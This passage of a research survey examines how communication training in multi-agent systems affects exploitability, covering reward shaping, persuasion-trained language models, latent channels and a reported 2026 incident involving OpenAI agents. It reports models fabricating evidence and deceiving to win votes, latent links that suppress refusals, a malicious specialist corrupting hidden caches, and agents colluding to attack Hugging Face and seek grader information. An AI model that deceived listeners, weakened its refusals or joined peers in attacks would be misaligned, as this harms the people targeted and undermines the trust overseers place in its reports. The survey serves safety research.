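A listening bonus lowers this threshold. Let w be the weight of the bonus, measured in the same units as the payoff. Training then favours listening when

q > (L − w) / (G + L).

| Weight of the bonus | Aligned share needed, equal stakes (G = 1, L = 1) | Aligned share needed, opponents' rounds worth more (G = 1, L = 3) |
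|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

With equal stakes, a bonus of weight 0.5 and 40% aligned partners, the listener learns to follow every message. It loses an average of 0.2 a round by doing so. The bonus of 0.5 more than offsets this loss during training, but the loss continues after the bonus is removed.

### When training corrects the habit

The mixture of partners is only part of the problem, because opponents also have to learn. Suppose every partner is an opponent that already sends false messages, and the stakes are equal. A listener that follows the messages loses 2d in payoff and earns a bonus of 2dw. If w is below 1, the loss is larger than the bonus, so training pushes the listener away from following the messages. It may also learn to name the opposite side, which earns both the payoff and the bonus until the opponent changes its code. If w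 is above 1, a listener that learns in small steps keeps following messages that are always false.

If the opponent has not yet learned to use the channel, however, its messages have no connection with the coin, so the listener's average payoff is zero for every value of d. Only the bonus affects d, and it raises d to ½. The listener has lost nothing so far, but an opponent that discovers how the listener responds to messages can now win every round.

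The listening loss trains the listener to respond to messages. This gets communication started because the speaker can then gain by influencing the listener. A hostile speaker can gain in the same way, and it can learn from that reward to deceive the listener.

If the listener's policy is frozen before the opponent learns, no later loss can change d. But the bonus may not have made this listener easier to manipulate. A listener trained only with aligned partners already has a reason to follow an honest code, because its payoff rises with d. Once it finds the code, it should reach d = ½ with or without the bonus.

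In that case, shaping mainly increases the number of agents that have an exploitable code, as the two losses did in Treasure Hunt. A fair test would therefore have to measure separately whether shaping leads more agents to learn to rely on messages and whether it makes those agents rely on them more heavily.

The listening score matches the loss exactly in the coin game, where every wrong response lowers the payoff by the same amount. For single decisions in general, the score only sets an upper limit on the loss. Messages cannot lower the listener's expected payoff, compared with its average behaviour without them, by more than half the L1 distance times the gap between its best and worst payoffs. A listener that uses messages to choose between two equally good actions can have a high score and lose nothing. Over a long task, however, small losses can add up, and one bad move can lead to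 a situation where the next mistake lowers the payoff more.

### What a signalling agent gives away

In the same game, a speaker risks revealing its secret choice to a hostile listener. Suppose its message matches that choice with probability ½ + s, and the listener knows the code and always follows it. On average, the speaker gains 2s per round with an aligned listener and loses 2s with a hostile one. If it doesn't know which kind it faces and the stakes are equal, it gains from revealing its choice only if more than half of its listeners are aligned, which is the same break-even point as before.

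The amount of information in the messages is a poor guide to this risk. If a message is right 60% of the time, it carries only 0.03 bits about the choice, but a hostile listener wins 0.2 a round. At 75%, the message carries 0.19 bits and the listener wins 0.5 a round.

Eccles and colleagues' signalling loss aims for a moderate amount of randomness in each situation, but this gives little protection against a hostile listener. With two symbols and a target of half the maximum entropy, a speaker that uses both equally often overall would send its usual symbol for each choice about 89% of the time. The listener would win 0.78 a round. The speaker's best defence is to send pure noise, but the loss penalises this because the randomness exceeds the target.

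A speaker has one advantage over a listener, because it can satisfy the signalling loss by reporting facts that are useless to an opponent, without revealing its choice. But if the task also rewards helping a partner, training will favour messages that help the partner decide what to do, and the same information is likely to be useful to an opponent.

### Why the usual guarantee does not apply

One of the NeurIPS reviewers described the two losses as a form of reward shaping. A well-known theorem identifies shaping rewards that leave an agent's best policy unchanged. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

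F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An agent that moves to a state of higher potential earns a bonus, but it pays the bonus back if it returns. Over an endless run, all the terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The agent cannot change this amount by acting differently, so the policy that was best without the extra reward is still best with it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

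*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several agents. Potential-based rewards leave the game's Nash equilibria unchanged, although they may change which one the agents reach.

Devlin and Kudenko illustrated this with a two-player game. The first player chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one, where both players earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they do not. Without shaping, the players learned to coordinate on the risky route in 72% of runs. A well-chosen potential raised this to 100%. A badly chosen one, which favoured the losing state, lowered it to 0%, but the players then settled on the safe route, which is also an equilibrium. When the players instead received a plain bonus of 30 for entering the losing state, they learned to miscoordinate, which is not an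 equilibrium of the original game.

Such a guarantee would be valuable for communication. A listener can always ignore the channel, so reward shaping that preserved the equilibria could not make exploiting the listener a stable outcome.

The signalling and listening losses do not meet the condition. In the coin game, a potential-based reward would be the same for every value of d, whereas the listening bonus grows with d. With the bonus, ignoring a speaker that sends noise is no longer a best response, so the babbling equilibrium disappears. The bonus is meant to remove this equilibrium when agents share a goal, but babbling is the safe outcome against an opponent.

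The losses also depend on the probabilities in an agent's policy. Two listeners could visit the same states and take the same actions but receive different scores because one was more likely to have acted differently after another message. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) discuss the same difficulty with a penalty on power, which they define as how much a partner could reduce an agent's reward by acting against it for one step. They point out that Nash's theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium once such a term makes the payoff depend on the strategy itself, so they had to prove separately that one exists under their penalty.

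Recent work has tried to extend the guarantee to more kinds of bonus. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) developed a way to convert bonuses that are complex, trainable functions into a form it covers. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that, at the last step of an episode, the method in effect subtracts all the bonuses the agent has collected. The method requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that an agent that has reached an optimal policy cannot exploit a bonus in this form.

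A similar deduction might let a listening reward start communication in a long task without permanently favouring it. This would not work in a one-step task such as adding digits, because the bonus and the deduction would arrive together and cancel, leaving the agents with their original exploration problem.

### The case for free listeners

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded speakers for influence in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They make the main counterargument, that influence through a channel must help a listener who is free to ignore it.

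The tests used two games in which five agents each pursued their own reward by collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and agents can't harvest while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so taking too many ruins the supply. In both games, an agent can gain in the short term by leaving others to clean or hold back from harvesting, but all agents do better if everyone cooperates.

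At each step, every agent sent one symbol that all the others received on the next step. Each agent had separate policies for acting and for sending messages. The acting policy learned only from the environment's reward. The message policy also received an influence reward for changing the probabilities of the other agents' next actions. This reward was a version of the causal influence of communication (CIC).

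A listener trained this way has no incentive to respond to messages just for the sake of responding, unlike one trained with the listening loss. In the coin game's terms, w is zero for the listener, and d should rise only if messages help on average.

The table gives the agents' total reward at the end of training.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agents, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
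| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward for actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward for actions, estimated with a learned model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

The standard agents had no message channel, so the gains in the second row combine the effects of the channel and the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents with a channel but no influence reward. The influence-trained agents collected more reward than these agents for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best results came when influence was the message policy's only reward. All the results use the best training settings found in a search, with five runs for each.

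The influence-trained agents still did best when Jaques and colleagues weighted the total reward by how equally the agents shared it. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points in each game, agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more reward themselves, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

Listeners that responded more to messages also earned more, which has been interpreted as evidence that the messages helped them. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but agents that learned well for other reasons might both respond more and earn more. A stronger test would compare each listener's reward with what it would have earned without the channel.

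Jaques and colleagues also suggest that listeners acted on messages only when this was useful, because a speaker's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. They note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would lose influence over time, but that this protection might not exist in a single encounter.

The influence reward does not require honesty, since CIC can be high whether the speaker is hostile or helpful. Eccles and colleagues observe that, for a fixed listener, the most influential messages need not relate to what the speaker has seen. The pressure to be honest has to come from the listener's ability to stop responding, which a listening loss weakens and freezing the listener's policy removes.

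Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative when it works through actions instead of messages. It was helpful in one of their demonstrations, where an agent could either eat apples or open a box in which another agent was trapped. Standard agents never opened the box, but those rewarded for influence did so in 88% of runs. The reward encouraged this because freeing the other agent changed what it did, not because the other agent benefited.

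The agents in the last row of the table learned to predict the others from their visible behaviour and used the predictions to estimate their own influence, without needing access to the others' networks or rewards. This matters for safety because a self-interested agent could presumably use the same method to find out what influences its partners' behaviour.

### Fading the reward out

If agents need shaping only to start communicating, one precaution is to reduce it to zero once they use the channel. Eccles and colleagues do not mention such a schedule when they describe their losses. Jaques and colleagues instead gradually increased the weight of the influence reward during training.

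In the coin game, setting w to zero removes the pressure to listen but does not change d directly. Whether d then changes depends on the partners the listener meets in the rest of its training. With aligned partners, the payoff keeps d at ½. With partners that send noise, the payoff is the same for every d, so the habit of listening may persist. The listener earns more by losing the habit only against opponents that exploit it.

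Fading out the bonus can therefore correct a listener that has learned to follow messages even though only 40% of its partners are aligned, as long as it keeps training with the same mix of partners. Fading does not help a listener that first meets an opponent after its policy is frozen. The reply by Eccles and colleagues is therefore strongest for agents that keep learning among partners with different goals, and weakest for a team trained entirely on a shared reward, as theirs was.

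The theorem on potential-based rewards would still not cover the losses if they were faded, because they do not have the required form at any weight. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that even for rewards of that form, the earlier proofs assumed fixed potentials.

### The nearest tests

No published experiment appears to have trained agents with and without these losses and then measured how much the same kind of adversary harms each group. Such an experiment would freeze both groups, train a new self-interested partner against each, and compare every agent's reward with what it would earn without the channel. It would also need to compare agents from the two groups that communicate equally well. Otherwise, the agents trained without the losses might look safer only because fewer of them had learned a code.

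In the public-goods experiment by Orzan and colleagues, the channel left the listener worse off, but the experiment had no comparison group trained without the loss functions of Eccles and colleagues. Two other experiments come closer to measuring the effect of rewarding channel use, one for signalling and one for listening, although neither used those loss functions.

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) studied an agent, Alice, whose movements could reveal its goal. Alice was trained alone and rewarded for reaching the correct one of two goals. Some versions also received a bonus for actions that revealed the goal, some received a penalty for them, and some received neither. The researchers then stopped training Alice and trained a second agent, Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching Alice.

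In the first game, both goals were in the top corners of a small grid. With the bonus, Alice revealed the goal by moving left or right on its first step. With the penalty, it moved straight up for as long as it could without lengthening its route. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when Alice revealed it. With neither, Bob's time fell between the two, but closer to its time with the bonus. In this game, rewarding an agent for signalling made it somewhat easier for a rival to read.

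In the second game, each agent needed a key to open the correct door, and Bob started closer to the doors. Alice could take the key for that door, which revealed the goal immediately, or detour to a master key that opened both doors. With the bonus, and also with neither bonus nor penalty, Alice always took the direct route, and Bob reached the door first or at the same time in about 100% of rounds. The penalty led Alice to take the detour in about half of the training runs, and Bob then won or tied much less than half the time.

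The bonus made no difference in the second game because Alice had already learned from the task to take a route that revealed everything. Strouse and colleagues studied actions instead of messages, so their result may not apply to invented codes. But it suggests that shaping increases an agent's exposure most when the task alone would have left the agent hard to read.

The closest evidence on rewarding agents for listening comes from an experiment that penalized it instead. In *The Power in Communication*, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) adapted Li and Dennis's penalty on power to discourage agents from depending on messages. In one task, a blue agent and a red agent each had a door to open, and a message told the blue agent whether the red one was hostile. Faced with adversarial messages, blue agents trained without the penalty earned 0.368 on average, while those trained with it earned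 0.497. Agents trained against adversarial messages earned 0.499, almost the same as those trained with the penalty.

Cooperating agents that trusted each other opened both doors in two steps, for a reward of 1. Agents trained with the penalty were less dependent but took three steps, which halves the team's reward under the rules of the game.

In the second task, three predators searched a grid for prey and shared messages. When Piazza and colleagues tested them in a competitive version of the game, predators trained without the penalty never succeeded, and those trained with it always did. In the cooperative version with messages switched off, the success rate was 84% for predators trained without the penalty and 100% for those trained with it.

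These results support the idea that dependence on messages makes agents vulnerable, but they do not isolate its effect. The penalty was calculated from hostile messages and actions, so it also gave the agents some preparation for an adversary. We also cannot assume that a bonus for listening would have an equally large harmful effect. The predators trained without the penalty already failed every time in the competitive test, so a listening bonus could not have worsened their result on that test.

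## What do language models learn when they are rewarded for persuading one another?

Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing each other through symbols that had no meaning at first. Language models start with a language their partners understand, so the same kind of reward can teach them to present evidence or to invent it. Most of the experiments use hidden-role games, in which some players secretly work against the rest. What the models learned depended largely on whether they were rewarded for any change in other players' views or only for a change towards the truth.

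### Allies and an enemy on one channel

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to play a simplified version of the video game Among Us. Four players are crewmates and one is an imposter, and only the imposter knows who is who. They move around a small grid of rooms, where the crewmates have tasks to finish and the imposter tries to kill them one at a time. Crewmates can't see what happens around them while they work on a task. When someone reports a body, the survivors each speak twice, in messages of up to 20 tokens (about 15 words), and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish every task. The imposter wins when only one crewmate is left.

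The two sides play a zero-sum game over a shared channel, so a crewmate can neither trust nor ignore everything it hears. After one death, two of the three other players share its goal. When only two crewmates remain, each has one ally and one enemy. In the coin game with equal stakes, following every message breaks even at that same ratio. Unlike the listener in the coin game, a crewmate can protect itself by comparing claims with what it saw.

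### A reward for true beliefs

The result of a game reveals little about which messages helped. When Sarkar and colleagues trained on results alone, even a model that had already learned to identify imposters lost the ability and voted for every player with equal probability. They therefore added two training terms based on a survey of whom each living crewmate would vote for, taken before the discussion and between messages. The answers don't affect the game, but the training program can score them against the imposter's true identity.

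One term trains the listeners:

listening loss = −log π(q | τ).

Here q is a vote for the true imposter, τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, and π(q | τ) is the probability that it would cast that vote. The other term rewards the speaker for raising these probabilities:

speaking reward = B(after the message) − B(before it), where B = Σₖ πₖ(q | τₖ).

B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter. If a message changes three crewmates' probabilities from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, B rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.6.

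Unlike the loss Eccles and colleagues used, this listening loss penalises a crewmate for being misled. A crewmate that suspects two players equally might, after hearing a message, give the true imposter a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Both responses change its behaviour by an L1 distance of 0.8, so Eccles and colleagues' loss would score them equally. Under the loss in the Among Us experiment, the first response lowers the crewmate's loss from 0.69 to 0.11, while the second raises it to 2.30. The crewmate can therefore learn to discount misleading messages if it encounters them during training.

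The speaking reward is less strict because it depends on what listeners conclude, not on the evidence that led them there. A crewmate that invents a sighting of the true imposter earns as much as one that reports a real sighting, if both are equally convincing.

### Invented evidence and a code of silence

Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Sarkar and colleagues used won fewer than 20% of its games, as did a 7-billion-parameter version. When trained with both the listening loss and the speaking reward, the smaller model won twice as often as with reinforcement learning alone. Most of this gain came from the listening loss, since models trained without the speaking reward already shared their suspicions.

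The imposter in these comparisons did not learn. The researchers then trained the two sides in turn, each against earlier versions of the other. They reversed the sign of the speaking reward for imposters, which rewarded them for drawing suspicion away from themselves. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the run. A team that keeps learning can thus remain competitive with an enemy trained to mislead it. However, the win rate doesn't isolate the value of the discussions, because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks.

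The imposters learned to imitate the way crewmates talked and to answer accusations by accusing someone else. Crewmates who had not witnessed the killing tended to support other players' claims, sometimes including the imposter's. These crewmates had the least information for checking what they heard, even though they stood to gain the most from listening.

The crewmates also lied, often making up evidence to persuade others to vote for the right player. The speaking reward allows this, and it can help the team in a single vote. But if crewmates, too, invent sightings, a false claim no longer identifies the imposter, and the channel becomes less useful for detecting an enemy. Sarkar and colleagues consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game. They could not determine whether it arose because small models recall events poorly or whether larger models would do the same.

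When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking. Only the imposter then spoke, so the crewmates voted it out and won almost every game. Their silence was a signal that the imposter did not know, and it would have failed as soon as the imposter kept quiet too. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the silence by freezing one crewmate's policy so that it kept talking. A high win rate against an opponent that does not adapt can therefore come from a private convention instead of better judgement.

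### A reward for moving votes

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, also found that rewarding wins alone gave erratic results. In one version of Werewolf, a model's average success peaked at about 88% during training but ended at about 38%. They therefore tried rewarding players directly for their effect on votes.

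In One Night Werewolf, players talk and then vote for the person they believe is the werewolf. The trained model played the Minion, who knows the werewolf's identity and wins if the werewolf's team wins. The model picked a target who was not the werewolf and received a higher reward when the other players cast more votes for that target and fewer for the werewolf, so it had to lead the group to a false conclusion to succeed.

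The second task came from Avalon, a game in which players vote on whether to approve a team for a mission. The trained model made one public statement about a proposed team. The other players voted once without seeing the statement and once after seeing it. The reward depended on whether the final decision went the way the model was supposed to push it, and on how many votes moved that way.

The other players were pretrained models that did not learn. The table shows how much each measure rose between the first 20 and the last 20 steps of training.

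| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Werewolf team's win rate | Approval decisions in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7% | 48.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 16.5% | 21.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8% | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2% | 6.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1% | 4.1% | 10.6% |

Every model improved at both tasks, but the ranking for vote steering is not very reliable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated that task four times with Qwen2.5-7B, the gains varied from 7.0% to 26.3%, almost as much as they varied between models.

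The experiments show that the trained speakers influenced votes, but not how they did it. Zhang and colleagues note that a speaker might succeed through evidence, clear language, repetition, confidence or a weakness of the particular listening model. The listeners were also fixed, so they could not learn that the Minion's accusations were misleading.

### Influence without knowledge

A persuasive speaker can harm its own side if it backs the wrong conclusion. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing only the instructions given to models that played the villagers' side in Werewolf. One instruction was to keep explicit beliefs about who the werewolves were, and the other was to plan how each message should affect the other players.

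Qwen3-4B's side won 21% of games with neither instruction, 12% with only the instruction about influence, 30% with only the one about beliefs, and 34% with both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that trying harder to persuade others helps only when the speaker has identified the right suspect, and otherwise spreads the speaker's mistakes.

Only Qwen3-4B did worse with the influence instruction alone. The other four models won between 2 and 9 percentage points more often with it. If Qwen3-4B's win rates of 21% and 12% each came from 100 games, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. All five models, however, did best with both instructions.

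Zhang and colleagues then trained models on whole games, with rewards for identifying roles and for influence. In Werewolf, villagers received the influence reward when others followed them in voting out a werewolf, so they had to be right as well as persuasive. Werewolves received it for successful deception, when villagers suspected each other or avoided voting for a werewolf.

In the nine-player game, the trained villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. In later tests against nine different models playing the werewolves, it ranged from 72% to 96%. Their guesses about who was a werewolf scored only between 0.52 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Good coordination must have made up for some of their uncertainty.

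These results have the same weakness as the crewmates' code of silence. One trained policy controlled all the villagers, and their opponents did not adapt to it. Some of the coordination could therefore depend on a convention that a learning opponent would discover and imitate.

### A prosecutor and a juror

The most direct test of rewarding influence without regard to truth comes from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model that did not learn. Apart from a small bonus for following the required format, the prosecutor's reward was

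juror's final belief in conviction − juror's initial belief.

The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, which made fabricated claims easier to identify. In the harder version, the juror began with a belief of 0.1. Before training, prosecutors with 4 and 8 billion parameters raised that belief by an average of 0.49 and 0.37, respectively. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, leaving the juror almost certain.

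Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different misleading or coercive tactics per trial increased by more than 25%. The prosecutors also fabricated more when Wei and colleagues had them sell houses or give nutrition advice, neither of which was part of their training.

Logical argument and fabrication were both associated with larger changes in belief, but the prosecutor's reward did not favour logic over fabrication. Not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, the trained versions accepted more of them than the untrained ones did. Rewarding persuasion had made the models worse at recognising falsehoods and more likely to state them.

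*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes another method that rewards a speaker for the listener's response. PROBE-RPO reads changes in the listener's beliefs from its outputs and uses them to reward the speaker throughout a conversation. This resembles the survey of the crewmates, but the aim is to make the speaker more persuasive.

In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite messages to make the next player more likely to give a reply the speaker wanted and less likely to give one it did not want. A frozen model stood in for the next player during training. In Avalon, the rewritten messages helped both sides, but they helped the evil side, which relies on deception, more than the good side. The evil side's win rate rose from 16.0% to 30.9%, and the good side's rose from 70.5% to 73.1%.

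Zhang, Ye and colleagues also tested their agents in Werewolf with 16 people, who played five games each. The human players cast an average of 1.08 votes per game against an agent whose messages were rewritten and 1.58 against the same type of agent without rewriting. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a speaker can learn persuasion from a frozen model and then use it on people.

### What the training rewards

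The table compares the terms by what they encourage and by what happens when a false message succeeds.

| Training term | What it encourages | Result when a false message works |
|---|---|---|
| Eccles and colleagues' listening loss | The listener changes its behaviour in response to messages | The listener scores as well as it would after an equally effective true message |
| Sarkar and colleagues' listening loss | The listener becomes surer of the true imposter | The listener's loss rises if the message leads it away from the imposter |
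| Sarkar and colleagues' speaking reward | Other crewmates become surer of the true imposter | The speaker gains if the conclusion is correct |
| Zhang and colleagues' reward for the Minion | Other players vote for someone who is not the werewolf | The speaker gains |
| Wei and colleagues' reward for the prosecutor | The juror becomes surer that it should convict | The speaker gains, whether or not the defendant is guilty |

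Rewarding listeners for responding to messages can leave them open to exploitation. Rewarding speakers for influence adds to this risk because they practice finding whatever moves their listeners. Rewarding listeners for true beliefs can teach them to resist deception, but this is harder outside a game because a negotiation or policy dispute may have no agreed answer to reward.

Even when the answer is available, a reward for true conclusions does not guarantee honest arguments. Wei and colleagues therefore penalised the methods of persuasion, deducting 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each type of misleading or coercive tactic that an automated auditor found in its arguments. After 200 steps, prosecutors trained this way used about 55% fewer of these tactics, but their persuasiveness had risen only about 26% since the start of training, far less than without the penalty. Coercion fell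 more than distortion. The auditor was the same model as the juror, so tactics that it failed to detect would have escaped the penalty.

Training the prosecutors to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at it, yet they used about as many misleading and coercive tactics as before. The reward still favoured persuasive falsehoods, so learning to recognise them did not stop the models from using them.

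*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares models trained to convince a judge with and without an opponent arguing the other side. Models trained with an opponent used more evidence from the source text as they improved. Those trained without one became more repetitive and adopted arguments that convinced their own judge but not other models. Competition might therefore discourage some of the tricks that work only on a particular judge.

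### Small speakers and fixed listeners

The speakers trained in the hidden-role games and trials had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models probably have. In the main tests, the listeners did not learn, except in the Among Us experiment, where the two sides trained in turn. Zhang and colleagues warn that if opposing agents learned at the same time, their strategies might escalate or cycle. Calvano and colleagues found such cycles in their simulations of biased speakers.

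Most of the settings also gave the models roles that encouraged deception or one-sided argument. Lying is correct play for a Minion, so it is weak evidence of how the same model would behave as an assistant. Wei and colleagues' results are more worrying because the prosecutors exceeded explicit limits on the evidence they could use.

Larger models can behave deceptively without any reward for persuasion. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with four agents and four rooms. Three rooms contained food, which was worth more to an agent that did not share it, and any agent that entered the fourth lost a point. Only one agent knew which room to avoid. The researchers tested eight frontier models as the informed agent and classified its behaviour as deceptive in 73% of runs. Rates for individual models ranged from 6% to 100%.

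Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, so that it includes keeping silent about the danger. But Claude Opus 5 proposed the harmful room to another agent in 90% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 82%. In both model families that they tested at several sizes, the more capable models were no less deceptive. They did not train the models, so their results do not show how much worse a reward for influence would make them.

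Distrust also had a downside in the experiment. When the informed agent gave an honest warning, the others often challenged it, and those that challenged it were twice as likely to enter the harmful room as those that did not.

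## Do language-model agents trained to work together become too ready to follow each other?

Agents can lose out by distrusting each other, as the four-room game showed, so developers have good reason to train language models to rely on one another. Evidence from 2026 suggests that such training can also make models less cautious. In one set of experiments, a channel trained only on harmless tasks made models more willing to answer harmful requests. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company after reading messages from other agents, and OpenAI partly attributes their behaviour to training in teamwork.

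### A trained link between two frozen models

Language models usually exchange text. The speaker generates its message one word or word fragment at a time, and the listener then processes it, which takes time and computing power. Latent communication avoids this by passing the speaker's internal numerical states to the listener. Different models represent the same content with different numbers, so engineers put a small trainable network, called a link, between them.

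Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how such a link works. Both models receive the user's query q. The link takes the speaker's internal states, h(q), and converts them into

z = f(h(q)),

a series of vectors in the format that the listener uses for words, although they need not correspond to any real words. The listener answers on the basis of both q and z. During training, both models stay frozen. The algorithm adjusts only the link, to reduce

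−log p(y | q, z),

where y is the correct answer and p is the probability that the listener gives it.

This is close to DIAL, in which the listener's errors also adjust the speaker's messages through a continuous channel. The vectors have no meaning fixed in advance, so they resemble an invented code more than text does. But the link, rather than either model, learns which inputs make a fixed listener produce the right answer, like the sender in Barrett and Skyrms's sensory-manipulation game.

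### Fewer refusals

Huzaifa and colleagues compared text with trained links in three arrangements of small models (1 to 8 billion parameters). In the first, one model plans and another solves the problem. In the second, three models work in a chain. In the third, two experts report to a model that summarises their work. The researchers trained the links only on harmless tasks, then gave each system harmful requests from four standard safety tests and scored how far it complied, from 0 to 100.

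| Arrangement | Harmful compliance: text / link | Maths problems solved: text / link | Tokens used: text / link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 4.4 / 31.1 | 51.5% / 65.3% | 729 / 511 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 / 31.7 | 58.3% / 59.5% | 1,042 / 501 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 / 20.8 | 80.6% / 76.8% | 1,123 / 532 |

The links made all three systems cheaper to run and usually improved their work on harmless problems, so a developer who tested only cost and accuracy would probably have adopted them. But harmful compliance rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and safety test. The exception was one test of the system with a summariser, where it fell from 18.8 to 11.8.

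Much of the increase seems to come from the first few words of the answer. The listener could still refuse, but the link made it less likely to start a refusal. The probability that its answer began with a refusal was 0.82 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it received text, but only 0.29 when it received input from the link. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with "Sorry", the two-model system's compliance score dropped from 31.1 to 1.6. When they forced it to begin with a five-token refusal, the score dropped to zero.

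Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that this happened because training rewarded finishing the task but not preserving refusals. On harmless tasks, a refusal is always a mistake, so training does not penalize a link that discourages refusals. For a similar reason, the listener in the door game was unprepared for a dishonest speaker.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The text systems had no trained component, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the channel from the effect of training it. A text system trained on the same harmless tasks might also have become less likely to refuse. The harmful requests came from the user, not the other model, so the experiment shows that a channel trained for cooperation can weaken a listener's safeguards, but not that the listener had become more obedient to its partner.

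Huzaifa and colleagues also found that hostile training of the links makes harmful compliance much worse, and that retraining only the links repairs much of the damage.

### When the speaker is malicious

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested what a dishonest team member can do with a latent channel. In their system, several specialists each hold part of the evidence needed to answer a question, and a coordinator combines what they send. Each specialist sends a short text statement and its KV cache, the internal record a model keeps of the text it has processed. A verifier can read the statements but not the caches.

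When all the specialists were honest, the latent system answered 22 of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 15 for a matching text-only system. This difference is statistically uncertain, but the latent system's advantage was clearer on a measure that gave partial credit. The coordinator relied on the caches. When Brito and Baquero removed a specialist with essential evidence, 10 of 21 previously correct answers became wrong.

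A malicious specialist could exploit this reliance by sending a plausible statement with an altered cache. The verifier missed such changes because it checked only the statements. In the strongest test, where the attacker had full access to the coordinator's network, correct answers fell from 21 to 5.

That is well below the 15 that the text system answered correctly with honest specialists, but the comparison is unfair to the latent system, because a malicious specialist can lie in text too. The clearer difference is that a third-party verifier can read a text message in full before the coordinator acts on it, and may notice that it contradicts other evidence. With a latent channel, the verifier may approve a statement that has little to do with what the coordinator receives.

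Latent channels don't always make a model follow its partner more closely. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to consult a game engine. With a text channel, the model adopted the engine's top recommendation 62% to 76% of the time across all tasks. With a latent channel, it did so 65% of the time when playing the game. When imitating recorded behaviour, it more often consulted the engine and then chose something else, and when writing commentary, it most often used the engine to explore hypothetical moves.

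The paper's explanation is that the text channel returned the same short summary however the model used it, so training settled on one way of responding. The engine had no incentive to mislead the model, and following it was often sensible. Still, the result suggests that how much a model defers depends on what its training made useful, as well as on whether the messages are words or numbers.

### Agents that followed their peers

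Agents that communicate in ordinary language can understand a bad suggestion and reject it, but they don't always do so. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents recognised that their peers were doing something wrong and joined in anyway.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks to work on separately, and some of the tasks were impossible. Some agents found a way to exchange messages, which led many of them to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of those joined the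 attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

The investigators had AI systems label the reasons for joining that 100 agents expressed during the hour when most agents joined. Each agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven wanted information about the program they believed would score their work, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

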